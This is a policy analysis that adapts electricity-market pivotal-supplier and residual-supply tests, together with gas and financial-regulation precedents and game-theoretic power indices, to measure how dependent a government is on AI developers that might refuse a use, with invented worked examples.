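Arnedillo (2011), a director at the Madrid office of the economic consultancy NERA, rejected the 2010 article's conclusion in *What Does the Evidence Really Say about the Residual Supply Index?* He argued that the RSI's apparent predictive power may have come from analytical and modelling errors, and that the evidence suggested the index was irrelevant to mark-ups. Swinand replied in the same journal, and Bataille and colleagues counted two contributions by Swinand and three by Arnedillo to the exchange in 2011.

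Errors in a simulation could produce a false link between the RSI and mark-ups. For example, a model that underestimated the cost of running power stations at busy times would overstate mark-ups in the same hours when the RSI tends to be low. The Dutch results give some reason to doubt the simulated costs, which exceeded the average market price in both 2004 and 2005. But such errors could also hide a real link, so weak evidence for the RSI does not prove that it is irrelevant.

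Bataille and colleagues, who worked at or with Germany's Monopolies Commission (an advisory body on competition), tested the index on German data for 2012. They found it a "decent indicator" of the profits available from market power, but with considerable weaknesses. They proposed supplementing it with a measure of how much a company would gain by withholding capacity. Two companies with the same RSI may have very different incentives to withhold capacity, because a company whose power stations are usually running gains more from a price rise than one whose stations are usually idle.

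### The dispute over California's figures

A regulator can use the RSI to count the hours when buyers needed particular sellers, even without a formula for prices. But in California, two groups of experts working for the same organisation reached very different totals. Their main test removed the three largest sellers at once and counted the hours when the remaining sellers could not meet demand.

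The state's grid operator, CAISO (2019), concluded that its market was probably uncompetitive in 55 hours in 2018. Its Department of Market Monitoring had counted about 325 such hours for 2017. The department replied in *Comments on CAISO's Analysis of Structural System-Level Competiveness* (2019), where it adopted several of the operator's changes but still counted 305 hours for 2018. Blanke's *Analysis of system level market power* (2019) reduced that count to 272 by including some offers of reserve capacity that the department had left out.

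| Hours in 2018 with an RSI below 1 | Largest seller removed | Two largest removed | Three largest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | 6 | 20 | 55 |
| Market monitor, including virtual supply | 5 | 17 | 43 |
| Market monitor, excluding virtual supply | 31 | 91 | 272 |

The disagreement was almost entirely about virtual supply. A trader who makes a virtual supply offer sells electricity in the day-ahead market and buys the same amount back on the day of delivery, without needing a power station. CAISO counted these offers because they compete with offers from power stations in the day-ahead market. It assumed that by the time of delivery, physical supply would replace them or the electricity would not be needed.

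The monitor objected that most of these offers added little competition. About half of the virtual supply that traders sold was paired with virtual purchases elsewhere on the grid, so the two cancelled out across the system. Many other offers were so expensive that the market would accept them only after prices had risen. Leaving out virtual supply added 260 hours to the monitor's May count, and traders offered an average of about 6,000 MW of it in those hours. But in about a third of them, accepted virtual purchases exceeded accepted virtual sales, so virtual trading increased demand.

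The monitor had the better argument on this point. An offer that is usable only at a very high price can limit how far a seller raises prices, but it cannot keep them at a competitive level. Counting all 6,000 MW as ordinary supply therefore made the largest sellers look easier to replace than they were. Excluding all of it may make them look slightly too hard to replace, since some virtual offers were competitively priced.

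Less controversial choices also changed the results. In *Analysis of Structural System-Level Competitiveness in the CAISO BAA*, Wang and Bautista Alderete (2019) showed that adding the electricity lost in transmission to demand raised the operator's count from 41 hours to 55. With a narrower measure of what power stations could supply, the count rose to 98. Across all the combinations of assumptions CAISO tried, the count ranged from no hours to almost every hour of the year.

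A change in ownership can also change the result, even if no power station opens or closes. When the monitor recalculated its 2017 figures to reflect a 2018 transfer of power stations between companies, the count rose from 325 hours to about 500.

### Ability to raise prices and actual conduct

Neither count shows that a seller did anything wrong. CAISO said that it had not examined whether sellers withheld electricity or raised prices above cost.

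Despite the monitor's count of 272 hours, Hildebrandt (2019), in *Department of Market Monitoring update*, found that California's prices were generally competitive in 2018, though well above competitive levels in some of the hours when the state relied most on gas-fired power stations. Blanke also found that during the 272 hours, sellers offered an average of 545 MW at between $990 and $1,000 per megawatt-hour, at or just below the $1,000 limit on offers. Most of that was imported electricity. Such offers deserve investigation, but they may reflect high costs, which the RSI does not measure.

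The index is most useful as a screen for choosing which sellers and hours a regulator should examine. Newbery recommended that market monitors collect data on companies' contracts so they can regularly study how the index relates to mark-ups. To show that a seller used its market power, the regulator also needs to compare the seller's offers with its costs and check whether it held back power stations it could have run profitably.

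## How can the tests be rewritten for AI models?

The pivotal-supplier test and the residual supply index (RSI) can work for AI if a government first determines which suppliers could do a particular task in time. A supplier's model has to be good enough, run on the right network, work in the agency's own systems and have enough computing capacity. The formula used for electricity then needs little change, but its result can range from total dependence to ample choice, depending on the task and how long the government can wait.

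No published study appears to have applied either test to AI suppliers. The version below adapts the electricity tests, so there is no record of how well it predicts the effect of a supplier's actual refusal.

Researchers have instead measured concentration in AI with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), and their results depend heavily on what they count. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the index for language-model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, put it at only about 1,150 for usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models. For frontier models grouped by their developers' nationality, the index nearly doubled, from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, as the United States and China pulled ahead. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026)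 calculated the index from each company's number of business relationships, not its sales. None of these figures shows whether a particular buyer could manage without a particular developer.

### Precedents in European law

European law already applies a close relative of the RSI to natural gas. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1938* (2017), most member states must be able to lose their largest piece of gas infrastructure and still meet demand on an exceptional day, of a kind expected once in 20 years. The calculation has the name N − 1:

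N − 1 = (EP + P + S + LNG − I) / D × 100%

EP is the capacity of the pipelines entering the country, P is domestic production, S is what storage sites can release in a day, and LNG is the capacity of liquefied natural gas terminals. I is the capacity of the largest single piece of infrastructure, and D is demand on the exceptional day. The result must be at least 100%. The formula is the RSI with a pipeline or terminal in place of a seller.

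Suppose a country can obtain 130 million cubic metres of gas a day, 45 million of it through one pipeline, and needs 90 million on the exceptional day. Without that pipeline it has 85 million, so the result is 85/90, or 94%, and the country falls short. The regulation also lets it deduct demand that would be cut in time by market-based measures, such as contracts that allow a factory's supply to be interrupted. If these measures save 10 million cubic metres, the result becomes 85/80, or 106%, and the country complies.

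The deduction is useful for AI, and so is the rule's requirement that a country treat several gas facilities as one when they depend on a common pipeline and cannot operate separately. Similarly, a test of what would happen if Anthropic refused to supply a government should treat all sellers of Claude as one source.

However, the gas formula was not designed to measure a company's power. If one company owned two separate pipelines, it could close both, but the formula would remove only the larger. The regulation therefore also tells governments to consider the loss of their largest supplier when they assess risks. It also acknowledges that a calculation based only on capacity needs to be supplemented by a more detailed analysis of how gas would flow.

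A second precedent is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate the technology providers that are critical to banks, insurers and other financial firms (European Union, *Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers*, 2022). Designated companies come under direct EU oversight.

According to CNMV (2025), Spain's securities regulator, the authorities made their designations by first collecting registers of financial firms' technology contracts. They then assessed each provider's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. The authorities weigh substitutability alongside other criteria, whereas the RSI expresses it as a number. But DORA establishes that a regulator can ask every firm in a sector which technology companies it relies on,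 and for what.

### How a model differs from a megawatt

Electricity from one power station can replace electricity from any other, and a customer can use each megawatt-hour only once. AI models are less interchangeable, because one may do a task well that another gets wrong. A developer can also run copies of the same model for any number of customers if it has enough computers.

The computers themselves are more like power stations. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) described capacity for inference (running a trained model) as scarce and perishable, since an idle hour cannot be saved for later. How much work a computer can do also depends on how quickly users need answers. Moving computers from one model to another is slow and costly, and a data centre may run short of electricity before it runs short of chips. A developer may therefore be able to offer an agency far less capacity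 next week than its total stock of computers suggests.

Model quality matters much more for some tasks than for others. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud to study which models businesses chose. No model led in every use. Programming customers relied on models close to the frontier, while much less capable models dominated translation and role-play. Even at the 90th percentile of use, customers chose models well below the best available. A government may therefore have dozens of potential suppliers for translation but very few for finding flaws in software.

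The result also depends on whether a government loses one model or all of a developer's models. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both for all its customers, but its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers could still switch to an older Claude model if it could do their work. If Anthropic had refused to serve them, they would have lost that option too.

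An auditor should test the effect of a refusal by removing all of a developer's models that need the developer's continuing consent. The auditor should test the effect of an outage or a dispute at a cloud company by removing everything the company hosts, which may include models from several developers. The second test matters because leadership in models changes hands more easily than control of the computers. The OECD found that developers had repeatedly contested the lead in model capabilities, while computing power and other key inputs remained strongly concentrated. The three largest cloud companies hold 63% of their market, according to *Artificial Intelligence*.

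### Eligible supply

Eligible supply is the amount of a given task that a supplier could do for the government in time. A supplier has eligible supply only if its model meets the capability threshold, the lowest acceptable performance on the task. The model must also be authorised to run on the agency's network, and the agency has to integrate it, which means connecting it to existing software, testing it and showing staff how to use it. The supplier also needs computing capacity that can serve that network.

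Authorisation and integration take time, so both have to be complete within the time horizon, which is how long the government can wait for a replacement before the task suffers. For each supplier i, eligible supply is:

Sᵢ = Kᵢ × Qᵢ × Rᵢ

K is the supplier's capacity for the task. Q is 1 if its model passes the capability threshold and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the model will be authorised and integrated within the time horizon and 0 otherwise. A supplier with a very capable model and ample capacity still has no eligible supply if the agency cannot get the model working in time.

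Capacity (K) should be measured in finished work, such as documents translated per hour, rather than in tokens, because two models may use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. It should also exclude computers that a supplier has committed to other customers, unless the supplier could move them to the government's work within the time horizon.

If S is the eligible supply of all suppliers together and D is the government's demand, the RSI of supplier j is:

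RSI = (S − Sⱼ) / D

As in electricity, the supplier is pivotal if the result is below 1.

The main change to the formula is how it treats contracted supply. Electricity regulators subtract only a seller's uncommitted supply, because they assume that sellers withhold power for profit. But an AI developer may refuse a use it objects to even at a loss, and its contract may exclude that use. The AI version therefore subtracts all of the developer's eligible supply, unless a contract requires it to serve the task and the government could enforce that contract within the time horizon.

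An open-weight model that the government runs on its own computers still counts as supply when the auditor removes everything else its developer sells. If a cloud company runs the model instead, that company can refuse to provide it.

### An invented example

Suppose an agency needs 100 units of work an hour and has five possible suppliers. All the figures are invented. A, B, C and E are developers that sell access to their own closed models. O is an open-weight model that the government runs on its own computers. Their capacities are:

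| Supplier | A | B | C | E | O | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of work per hour | 400 | 300 | 300 | 80 | 60 | 1,140 |
| Share of capacity | 35% | 26% | 26% | 7% | 5% | 100% |

The HHI of this capacity is about 2,690. It stays there whatever the agency wants to do and however long it can wait, but the RSI changes completely:

| | Routine task, today | Routine task, within six months | Harder task, within a year |
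|---|---|---|---|
| Models that pass the capability threshold | All five | All five | A and E |
| Models authorised and integrated in time | A | A, B and C | All five |
| Total eligible supply | 400 | 1,000 | 480 |
| A's RSI | 0 | 6 | 0.8 |
| RSI of the other eligible suppliers | None eligible | 7 for B, 7 for C | 4 for E |
| HHI of total capacity | 2,690 | 2,690 | 2,690 |

If A refuses the routine task today, the agency cannot use AI for it, because the four other models that are good enough are not ready. If the agency can wait six months, B and C can together supply 600 units, six times what it needs.

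For the harder task, A is pivotal again. Without A, only E's 80 units remain, so the agency is 20 units short. A could meet demand four times over without E. E has only 7% of all capacity, but if A refuses, the agency loses a fifth of the work with E and all of it without E.

The tests are likely to give more extreme results for AI than for electricity, where a large seller's RSI is often close to 1. An AI supplier that lacks an authorisation can offer nothing, however large it is, whereas a power station breakdown removes a small part of a market's supply.

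A very high RSI is also less reassuring than it seems, because it doesn't depend on how many companies own the remaining supply. A's RSI would still be 6 if a single company owned all 600 remaining units, leaving the agency with one alternative instead of two. The number of suppliers that would have to refuse together must be calculated separately.

The factors Q and R should stay at either 0 or 1, because replacing them with probabilities would be misleading. Suppose that A is ready for the routine task and that B, the only possible alternative, has an even chance of being authorised in time. B's expected supply is 150 units, which would give A an apparently safe RSI of 1.5. But the agency will have either 300 units from B or none, so A's RSI will be either 3 or 0. The auditor should report both results and their odds.

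Quality sometimes comes in degrees. Suppose a model handles 70% of cases acceptably. If staff can quickly spot its failures and handle those cases themselves, the auditor could reasonably count 70% of its capacity. If the errors are hard to spot and do serious harm, the model should fail the threshold altogether.

### How the choices decide the result

California's grid operator and its market monitor reached very different results for the same year because they counted supply differently. An AI test depends even more on judgement, because the people running it have to choose the task, its deadline, the capability threshold and the time horizon. Any of these choices can change whether a company counts as pivotal.

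The first change is to account for deadlines. Electricity customers need their power at once, but, as *Spot Markets for AI Inference* pointed out, software agents and data systems that use AI produce a lot of work that can wait minutes or hours. Suppose the agency's staff send the harder task to a model during an eight-hour day, at 100 units an hour, and need the results by the next morning. Daily demand is 800 units, and E can process 1,920 units a day by running around the clock at 80 units an hour. Measured over the day instead of the hour, A's RSI rises from 0.8 to 2.4, so A is no longer pivotal, even though no supplier has added capacity.

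The agency could also reduce its demand, as the gas rule allows. If it postponed the 20 least urgent units each hour or gave them to human staff, E's 80 units would cover the rest and A's RSI would be 1. This works only if the agency knows which work is least urgent and has the staff to do it.

Defining a task too broadly can hide an agency's dependence on a supplier. Suppose that 90 of the agency's 100 units are routine and 10 are hard, and that A, B and C are authorised but E is not. An auditor who treated all the units as routine would give A an RSI of 6. But B and C cannot do the hard work, so A's RSI for those 10 units is 0. If the agency cares most about the hard units, the combined figure is misleading. The auditor should test each kind of work separately, and so must also decide how finely to divide the work.

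The capability threshold is the easiest choice to abuse. If officials set it at the score of the model they already use, every model that scores slightly lower is excluded, and the current supplier becomes indispensable by definition. Officials who want to play down their dependence can set it so low that almost any model passes. It would be fairer to set the threshold before testing and have experienced staff judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

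The time horizon affects how many suppliers pass the threshold, because good models appear so often. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A new version in the top quarter of capability arrived on average about every two weeks. The leading versions it studied from four developers each faced between 48 and 74 rival releases of comparable or better models while on sale. If a task has a fixed threshold, more suppliers will therefore tend to pass it every few months.

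Some thresholds rise, however. An agency that defends computer networks may need a model at least as good as the ones attackers are using. A model that was good enough last year may not be good enough now, so waiting doesn't necessarily give the agency more choice.

The government can also change the result by buying computers. If it raised O's capacity from 60 units to 100, no developer would be pivotal for any task that O could do, once O was authorised and integrated. The extra capacity would not change the result for the harder task, because O would still fail the threshold. Control Risks, a consultancy, similarly advises company boards to decide deliberately where they need a frontier model, because smaller, open or locally hosted models could serve a significant share of existing uses well.

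Because the test involves so many choices, an auditor should publish a range of results instead of one figure. If A is pivotal at every plausible threshold for the first three months and at none of them after a year, the government needs A in the short term but can later do without it. If A is pivotal only when the threshold is set at A's own score, there is little reason to call it indispensable.

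### How readily buyers switch between models

The time horizon is meaningful only when compared with an estimate of how long a replacement takes. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenRouter, where a buyer can switch models by changing one name in its software. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier version there lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Customers left because better alternatives had arrived, while the version's own price and quality usually changed little or not at all.

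Customers don't all switch to a new model at once, because they first test it on their own work and adapt their software. Zhang and colleagues estimated that half of the eventual shift took about five and a half weeks. At that pace, 12% of the shift is complete after one week, 40% after four weeks and 96% after 26. A time horizon of one week is therefore very different from one of six months, even for buyers who find it easy to switch.

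How quickly a frontier version lost share also depended on the use. Its share of programming work halved in about nine weeks and its share of role-play in about seven months, while its share of translation did not fall at all over the first year. Translation customers may have stayed because the model already did the job, rather than because they couldn't leave. Data on voluntary switching show how often customers want to move, which can differ greatly from how quickly they could move if a supplier cut them off.

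It also matters where the customers went, because a move from an old Claude model to a new one is little evidence about whether they could replace Anthropic. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs*, an early study of three model releases, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its customers mainly from the previous Sonnet model, with no obvious effect on rivals. Demirer and colleagues later found the same pattern for Anthropic's Sonnet models in general.

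Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, attributed about four fifths of a frontier version's losses in its first year to newer models from other developers. An alternative method attributed more of the losses to the developer's own newer versions, but rivals still accounted for the largest share. The two findings are compatible if customers first upgrade to their usual developer's next model and then gradually move to competitors over the following months. The slower move to competitors is the relevant one for a government that has lost a developer as a supplier.

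A firm that already uses a second model should be able to replace its main one faster, but Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month. The share using several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model and seem to have been experimenting with the others. The figures also count models rather than developers, so a firm counted as using two models could still depend on one developer for both.

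Individuals spread their use more widely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users of chat assistants and found that 82.4% used at least two models and 52.9% used at least three. The respondents were unusually comfortable with technology. Opening a second chat assistant is also far easier than rebuilding an agency's software, so the result is most relevant to government offices that use AI for drafting and research, where staff could start using another authorised assistant almost at once.

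Buyers have also moved towards open-weight models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers had only 23% of the traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers closed models from every developer. Still, the fall is large enough to suggest that many customers who once paid extra for a closed model could manage without one. The leading developers' traffic kept growing in absolute terms, so the shift reflects where customers sent new work as well as whether they moved existing work.

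None of this evidence comes from government agencies, which usually need security authorisation and a contract before they can start integrating a model. The OpenRouter data also exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, and Zhang and colleagues expected companies with thoroughly tested systems to move more slowly. Five and a half weeks is therefore best read as roughly how long integration takes under favourable conditions. An estimate for an agency should also include time for authorisation and contracting, although a government can shorten these procedures in an emergency.

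### What data an auditor would need

Public benchmarks and market shares would not be enough to run the test. Most of the information is inside agencies or with their suppliers:

| Part of the test | What the auditor needs to know | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | The volume of each task at busy times, and how long the work can wait | The agency's usage records |
| Capability | How well each model does a sample of the agency's real work | Tests with a pass mark fixed beforehand |
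| Authorisation | Which models can run on each network, and how long approval takes for others | Officials responsible for network security |
| Integration | How long it takes to move the task to another model | Rehearsals with the current model switched off |
| Capacity | How much of the task each supplier could do on that network, at the speed required | Suppliers and cloud companies |
| Consent | Who can refuse the use, and which products depend on the same developer or host | Contracts, licences and usage policies |

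Financial regulators are already trying to collect some of the data these tests need. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested ways to track financial firms' dependence on AI suppliers. Authorities could keep registers of critical AI services and count how many rely on a single provider or on closely connected ones. They could also compare the cost and performance of services, using public sources such as language model leaderboards, to judge how easily firms could substitute one for another.

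An auditor could use leaderboards to help decide which models to test, but not to find the value of Q for a particular task. A model with a high general score may do badly on an agency's old forms or specialised vocabulary, even when a lower-scoring model handles them well.

The Financial Stability Board also reported difficulties that would affect a government's audit. When financial firms modified a model obtained from another company, some classified the result as a third-party model and others as their own. In an RSI calculation, that inconsistency could make a contractor's product look like an independent alternative to Claude when it was built on Claude. The authorities also found it hard to judge how critical a service was, and the board warned that surveys alone might not be enough.

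The authorities that the board surveyed also collected AI monitoring data too rarely for a market that changes so fast. Fewer than half gathered it every year, and none more often. A frontier model can lose half its market share in twelve weeks, so a list of eligible suppliers could be badly out of date before the next annual survey. An auditor could update most of the information on a slower schedule and repeat the capability tests whenever a promising model appeared.

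An agency is more likely to guess its integration time than any other figure. Control Risks advises boards to ask how quickly they could find a substitute if their main model disappeared tomorrow. An agency can answer that question by switching the model off for one task, moving the work to another supplier and recording how long it takes before staff accept the results. The rehearsal would also shorten the next replacement, because the agency would already have connected and tested a second model.

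## How many suppliers would have to refuse together?

The residual supply index (RSI) removes one supplier at a time, so it doesn't show whether an agency could cope if several refused together. To find out, an auditor can remove suppliers in groups and look for the smallest group the agency cannot do without. In the invented example, all four developers would have to refuse before the agency ran short. But that count holds only if each developer decides for itself whether to refuse. With its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government made that decision for Anthropic, so a foreign government may have to count all American developers as one supplier.

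### PJM's three-pivotal-supplier test

PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. It tests sellers in groups of three. Bowring and Josyula (2015), in *Overview of Three Pivotal Supplier Test*, explained the method for Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM's markets. To test seller j, PJM removes that seller and the two largest sellers in the market:

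RSI₃ = (S − S₁ − S₂ − Sⱼ) / D

S and D are again total supply and demand, S₁ and S₂ are the supplies of the two largest sellers, and Sⱼ is the supply of seller j. If the result is below 1, the rest of the market could not meet demand, so the three sellers are jointly pivotal and seller j fails the test. To test either of the two largest sellers, PJM removes the three largest.

Testing three sellers together is much stricter than testing one alone. Suppose five sellers can each supply 40 MW and buyers need 100 MW. Without one seller, the others could supply 160 MW, and without two they could supply 120 MW. Without three they could supply only 80 MW, so all five sellers fail the test, though the market has twice the capacity it needs. A market with three sellers or fewer can never pass, because removing three leaves no supply.

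PJM uses the test across its whole region and also around congested power lines, where very few companies may own the power stations that can relieve the congestion. PJM used to cap these local stations' offers all the time, but now it does so only if the owner fails the test. It then uses the lower of the owner's asking price and an offer based on the owner's costs, so failing makes no difference to an owner that already asks no more than its costs.

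### Why three?

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had doubts about testing three sellers together. In January 2005 it told PJM to consider removing only two, because a stricter test might cap offers in markets that were already competitive. Mirant and Constellation, two power companies, objected to testing groups at all, arguing that FERC's own pivotal test was for a single seller acting alone, according to FERC's *Order Setting Filings for Hearing* (2005). FERC rejected complaints against the three-seller test in February 2009 but required PJM to change how it treated sellers that failed, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Upholds PJM Supplier Test Decision but Requests Modifications* (2009).

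California's grid operator uses the same test, and FERC asked the operator's expert committee whether it was appropriate. Bushnell, Harvey and colleagues (2013) conceded in *Report on the Appropriateness of the Three Pivotal Supplier Test* that there might be no strong theoretical reason to test three suppliers rather than two. If all sellers have similar costs, testing three is too strict, because a market can fail the test even when the smaller sellers could replace the output of the two largest and most of the third's.

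On the other hand, the test counts all spare supply as competition, even if it is very expensive or cannot reach buyers because another power line is full. Removing a third seller helps compensate for this. The committee could not tell whether it compensated too much or too little, but considered three sellers a reasonable balance.

The committee also looked for an answer in sellers' offers from August to December 2012. A jump in high offers at a particular level of concentration would have suggested where to set the threshold. On the power lines it studied, the three largest sellers were more likely than smaller ones to ask for over 120% of a benchmark based on their costs. But it made little difference whether the line failed a two-, three- or four-seller test. Some sellers may have kept their offers down because they expected the operator to cap them, so these data can't show how sellers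 would behave under a looser rule.

The choice affected how many offers the operator could cap. Over those five months, the three-seller test made about 552 gigawatt-hours of high-priced offers subject to caps. A two-seller test might have exempted about 285 of those gigawatt-hours.

Bowring and Josyula defended the three-seller test by comparing its two possible errors. If the test fails a seller without market power, PJM sets that seller's offer at its marginal cost. A competitive seller would ask that price anyway, so they put the cost of this error at zero. They considered the cost large when the test passes a seller with market power, because buyers then pay too much. If Bowring and Josyula are right, the test should err on the side of failing sellers.

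Their argument depends on PJM estimating costs correctly. Bushnell and colleagues pointed out that some power stations can run for only a limited time or start only a limited number of times. The true cost of running such a station today includes the more valuable electricity it might have produced later. If the cap ignores this, the station may run too much early in the summer and be unavailable when electricity is scarcer.

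FERC commissioner James Danly also thought false alarms were harmful. In *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, he objected that only a handful of sellers had ever passed the test in PJM's capacity market, and that reviewing all the other sellers' offers would push prices artificially low.

False alarms would also cost a government money. Capping an offer would not fix its dependence on three AI developers, so it would have to pay for a remedy, such as a contract with a fourth developer or computers to run an open-weight model. Erring on the side of strictness therefore makes sense when the remedy is cheap, but not when it means building a national model from scratch.

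Like the RSI, a group test doesn't show whether sellers would want to withhold supply. The Brattle Group (2007), a consultancy, found in a review for PJM that US grid operators have dealt with this in two substantially different ways. PJM and California rely mainly on tests of market structure. New York, New England and the Midwest look at the price a seller actually asked for and how much that raised the market price. A government could similarly wait to see which developers refuse, but by then it might already have lost the supply.

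### When a whole region fails

PJM also applies the test to its capacity auctions, in which it pays power stations in advance to be available in a future year. In the auction for 2025/2026, the whole PJM region failed the test, so offer caps applied to all existing power stations, according to PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024). The region's reserves were 18.5% of peak demand, only 0.7 percentage points above the target, and 20.7 MW of year-round capacity went unsold. With so little spare capacity, the region was almost certain to fall short without three large companies.

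The region failed the test again in the auction for 2028/2029, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), but this time PJM would have been more than 5,500 MW below its requirement even if it had accepted every offer. The requirement includes a large reserve, so PJM may still be able to serve all its customers. As in California's peak hour of 2000, every seller was pivotal on its own, so PJM could learn nothing more by removing three at once.

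### The smallest refusing coalition

PJM always removes three sellers, but an auditor of AI suppliers can let the number vary and report how many refusals it would take to cause a shortage. A refusing coalition is a group of suppliers that all decline the same government use. It is sufficient if its members are jointly pivotal:

S − (combined supply of the coalition) < D

The smallest sufficient refusing coalition is the smallest group of suppliers whose joint refusal would leave demand unmet. If the suppliers' capacities simply add up, the auditor can easily find it by removing the suppliers that could refuse, from largest to smallest, until the rest cannot meet demand. No other group of the same size would remove more supply, so if the three largest of these suppliers cannot cause a shortage together, no other three can.

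Suppose all five suppliers in the invented example are now eligible for the same task. A can supply 400 units an hour, B and C 300 each, E 80 and O 60. O is the open-weight model the government runs on its own computers, so only the other four can refuse.

| Developers that refuse | Supply left | If demand is 100 | If demand is 150 | If demand is 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 740 | Met | Met | Met |
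| A and B | 440 | Met | Met | Met |
| A, B and C | 140 | Met | 10 short | 260 short |
| A, B, C and E | 60 | 40 short | 90 short | 340 short |

At a demand of 100, all four developers have to refuse. At 150, A, B and C are enough. E's decision then makes no difference, because its 80 units cannot fill the gap if the other three refuse, and the agency doesn't need them if any of the three stays. PJM's test would match this result. Without the three largest suppliers, the RSI is 1.4 at a demand of 100, which passes, and 0.93 at 150, which fails.

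A little extra capacity can therefore be valuable. At a demand of 150, raising O's capacity from 60 units to 70 would let the agency manage without A, B and C, so E would have to refuse as well. If O could supply all 150 units, no coalition of developers could leave the agency short.

Removing the largest suppliers first can give the wrong answer when suppliers share computers. Suppose B's and C's models both run in one cloud company's data centre, which has capacity for 300 units in total, and the company can quickly switch all of it to either model. If A and B refuse, C takes over the whole data centre and the agency still has 440 units. If A and E refuse, the agency has only 360, because B and C together cannot supply more than 300. At a demand of 400, A and E can therefore cause a shortage, although A and B cannot. The auditor then has to test every coalition, but four developers can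 form only 15.

### Veto players and power indices

Cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can achieve by acting together, has close equivalents for these ideas. In one kind of game, every group of players either wins or loses. If a group of suppliers wins when it can meet demand, then a pivotal supplier is a veto player, meaning one who belongs to every winning group. A jointly pivotal group corresponds to a blocking coalition, which is a group without which the remaining players cannot win.

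The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik (1954) proposed a way to measure each member's power in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. They imagined the members joining a bill's supporters one by one, in every possible order. In each order, one member's support turns a losing group into a winning one. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of orders in which that member does this.

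Shapley and Shubik applied their power index to the UN Security Council, which then had eleven members. A resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. On this index, the permanent members had 76/77 of the power, or 98.7%, and the other six shared the rest.

John Banzhaf, a lawyer, counted combinations of votes instead of orderings. His *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965) measured a member's power by the number of combinations in which that member could change the result by switching sides. One of his cases was the governing board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A majority was 58. Any two of the three members with the most votes could reach it, and no combination could reach it without two of them. The member with 21 votes, 18% of the total, therefore had no power.

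The same calculations show how much each developer in the invented example matters to a joint refusal:

| Demand | Developers that must refuse | Shapley-Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A, B, C and E | 25% each | 25% each |
| 150 | A, B and C | 33% each for A, B and C, 0% for E | 33% each for A, B and C, 0% for E |
| 400 | A and any two of B, C and E | 50% for A, 17% each for the others | 40% for A, 20% each for the others |

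At a demand of 100, E has as much power as A, which is five times its size, because either can prevent a shortage by continuing to supply the agency. At 150, E has no power, like the Nassau County member with 21 votes. At 400, E has power again, as much as B or C, although each has nearly four times its capacity.

The indices measure how power is divided among the developers, so they add up to 100% whether a joint refusal is likely or almost impossible. They also give equal weight to every order or combination, as if developers refused at random. The size of the smallest coalition is more useful to a government, especially if an auditor can also estimate how likely its members are to refuse.

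### When refusals are linked

At a demand of 100, any one of the four developers is enough to prevent a shortage. If each refuses independently with a probability of one half, the probability that all four refuse is:

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16 = 6.25%

At a demand of 150, only three have to refuse, so the probability doubles to 12.5%.

These figures can be far too low if something could make all the developers refuse at once. Let q be the probability of such a shared cause, and let r be the probability that a developer refuses for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. The probability that all four refuse is then:

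q + (1 − q) × r⁴

Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of refusing. If their decisions are independent, all four refuse only once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that half of each developer's 10% comes from a shared cause, so q is 5% and r is about 5.3%. The chance that all four refuse rises to about 5%, or one in 20. Almost all of this comes from the shared cause, so adding a fifth developer exposed to the same cause would barely reduce the chance that they all refuse.

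Links between developers can also make a joint refusal less likely, because one developer's refusal gives its rivals a chance to win the work. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, OpenAI, Google and others stayed largely quiet and sought their own deals with US national security agencies, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. A government should therefore look for causes that would affect several developers in the same way.

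Common ownership is the simplest case. Electricity regulators count affiliated companies as one seller because one owner can decide for all of them. If C and E had the same owner, three decisions to refuse, instead of four, would cause a shortage at a demand of 100.

Minority investments are harder to classify. Google develops its own models and has invested in Anthropic, but a minority investor usually cannot order a company to turn a customer away. An auditor should count two such developers as separate suppliers unless the investor has rights that let it block a sale.

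A shared cloud host can link developers that have no common owners. Buying the same models through a second cloud would remove this link but would not protect the government from an order to the developers themselves.

### The US order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US order to suspend foreign nationals' access came three days later. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

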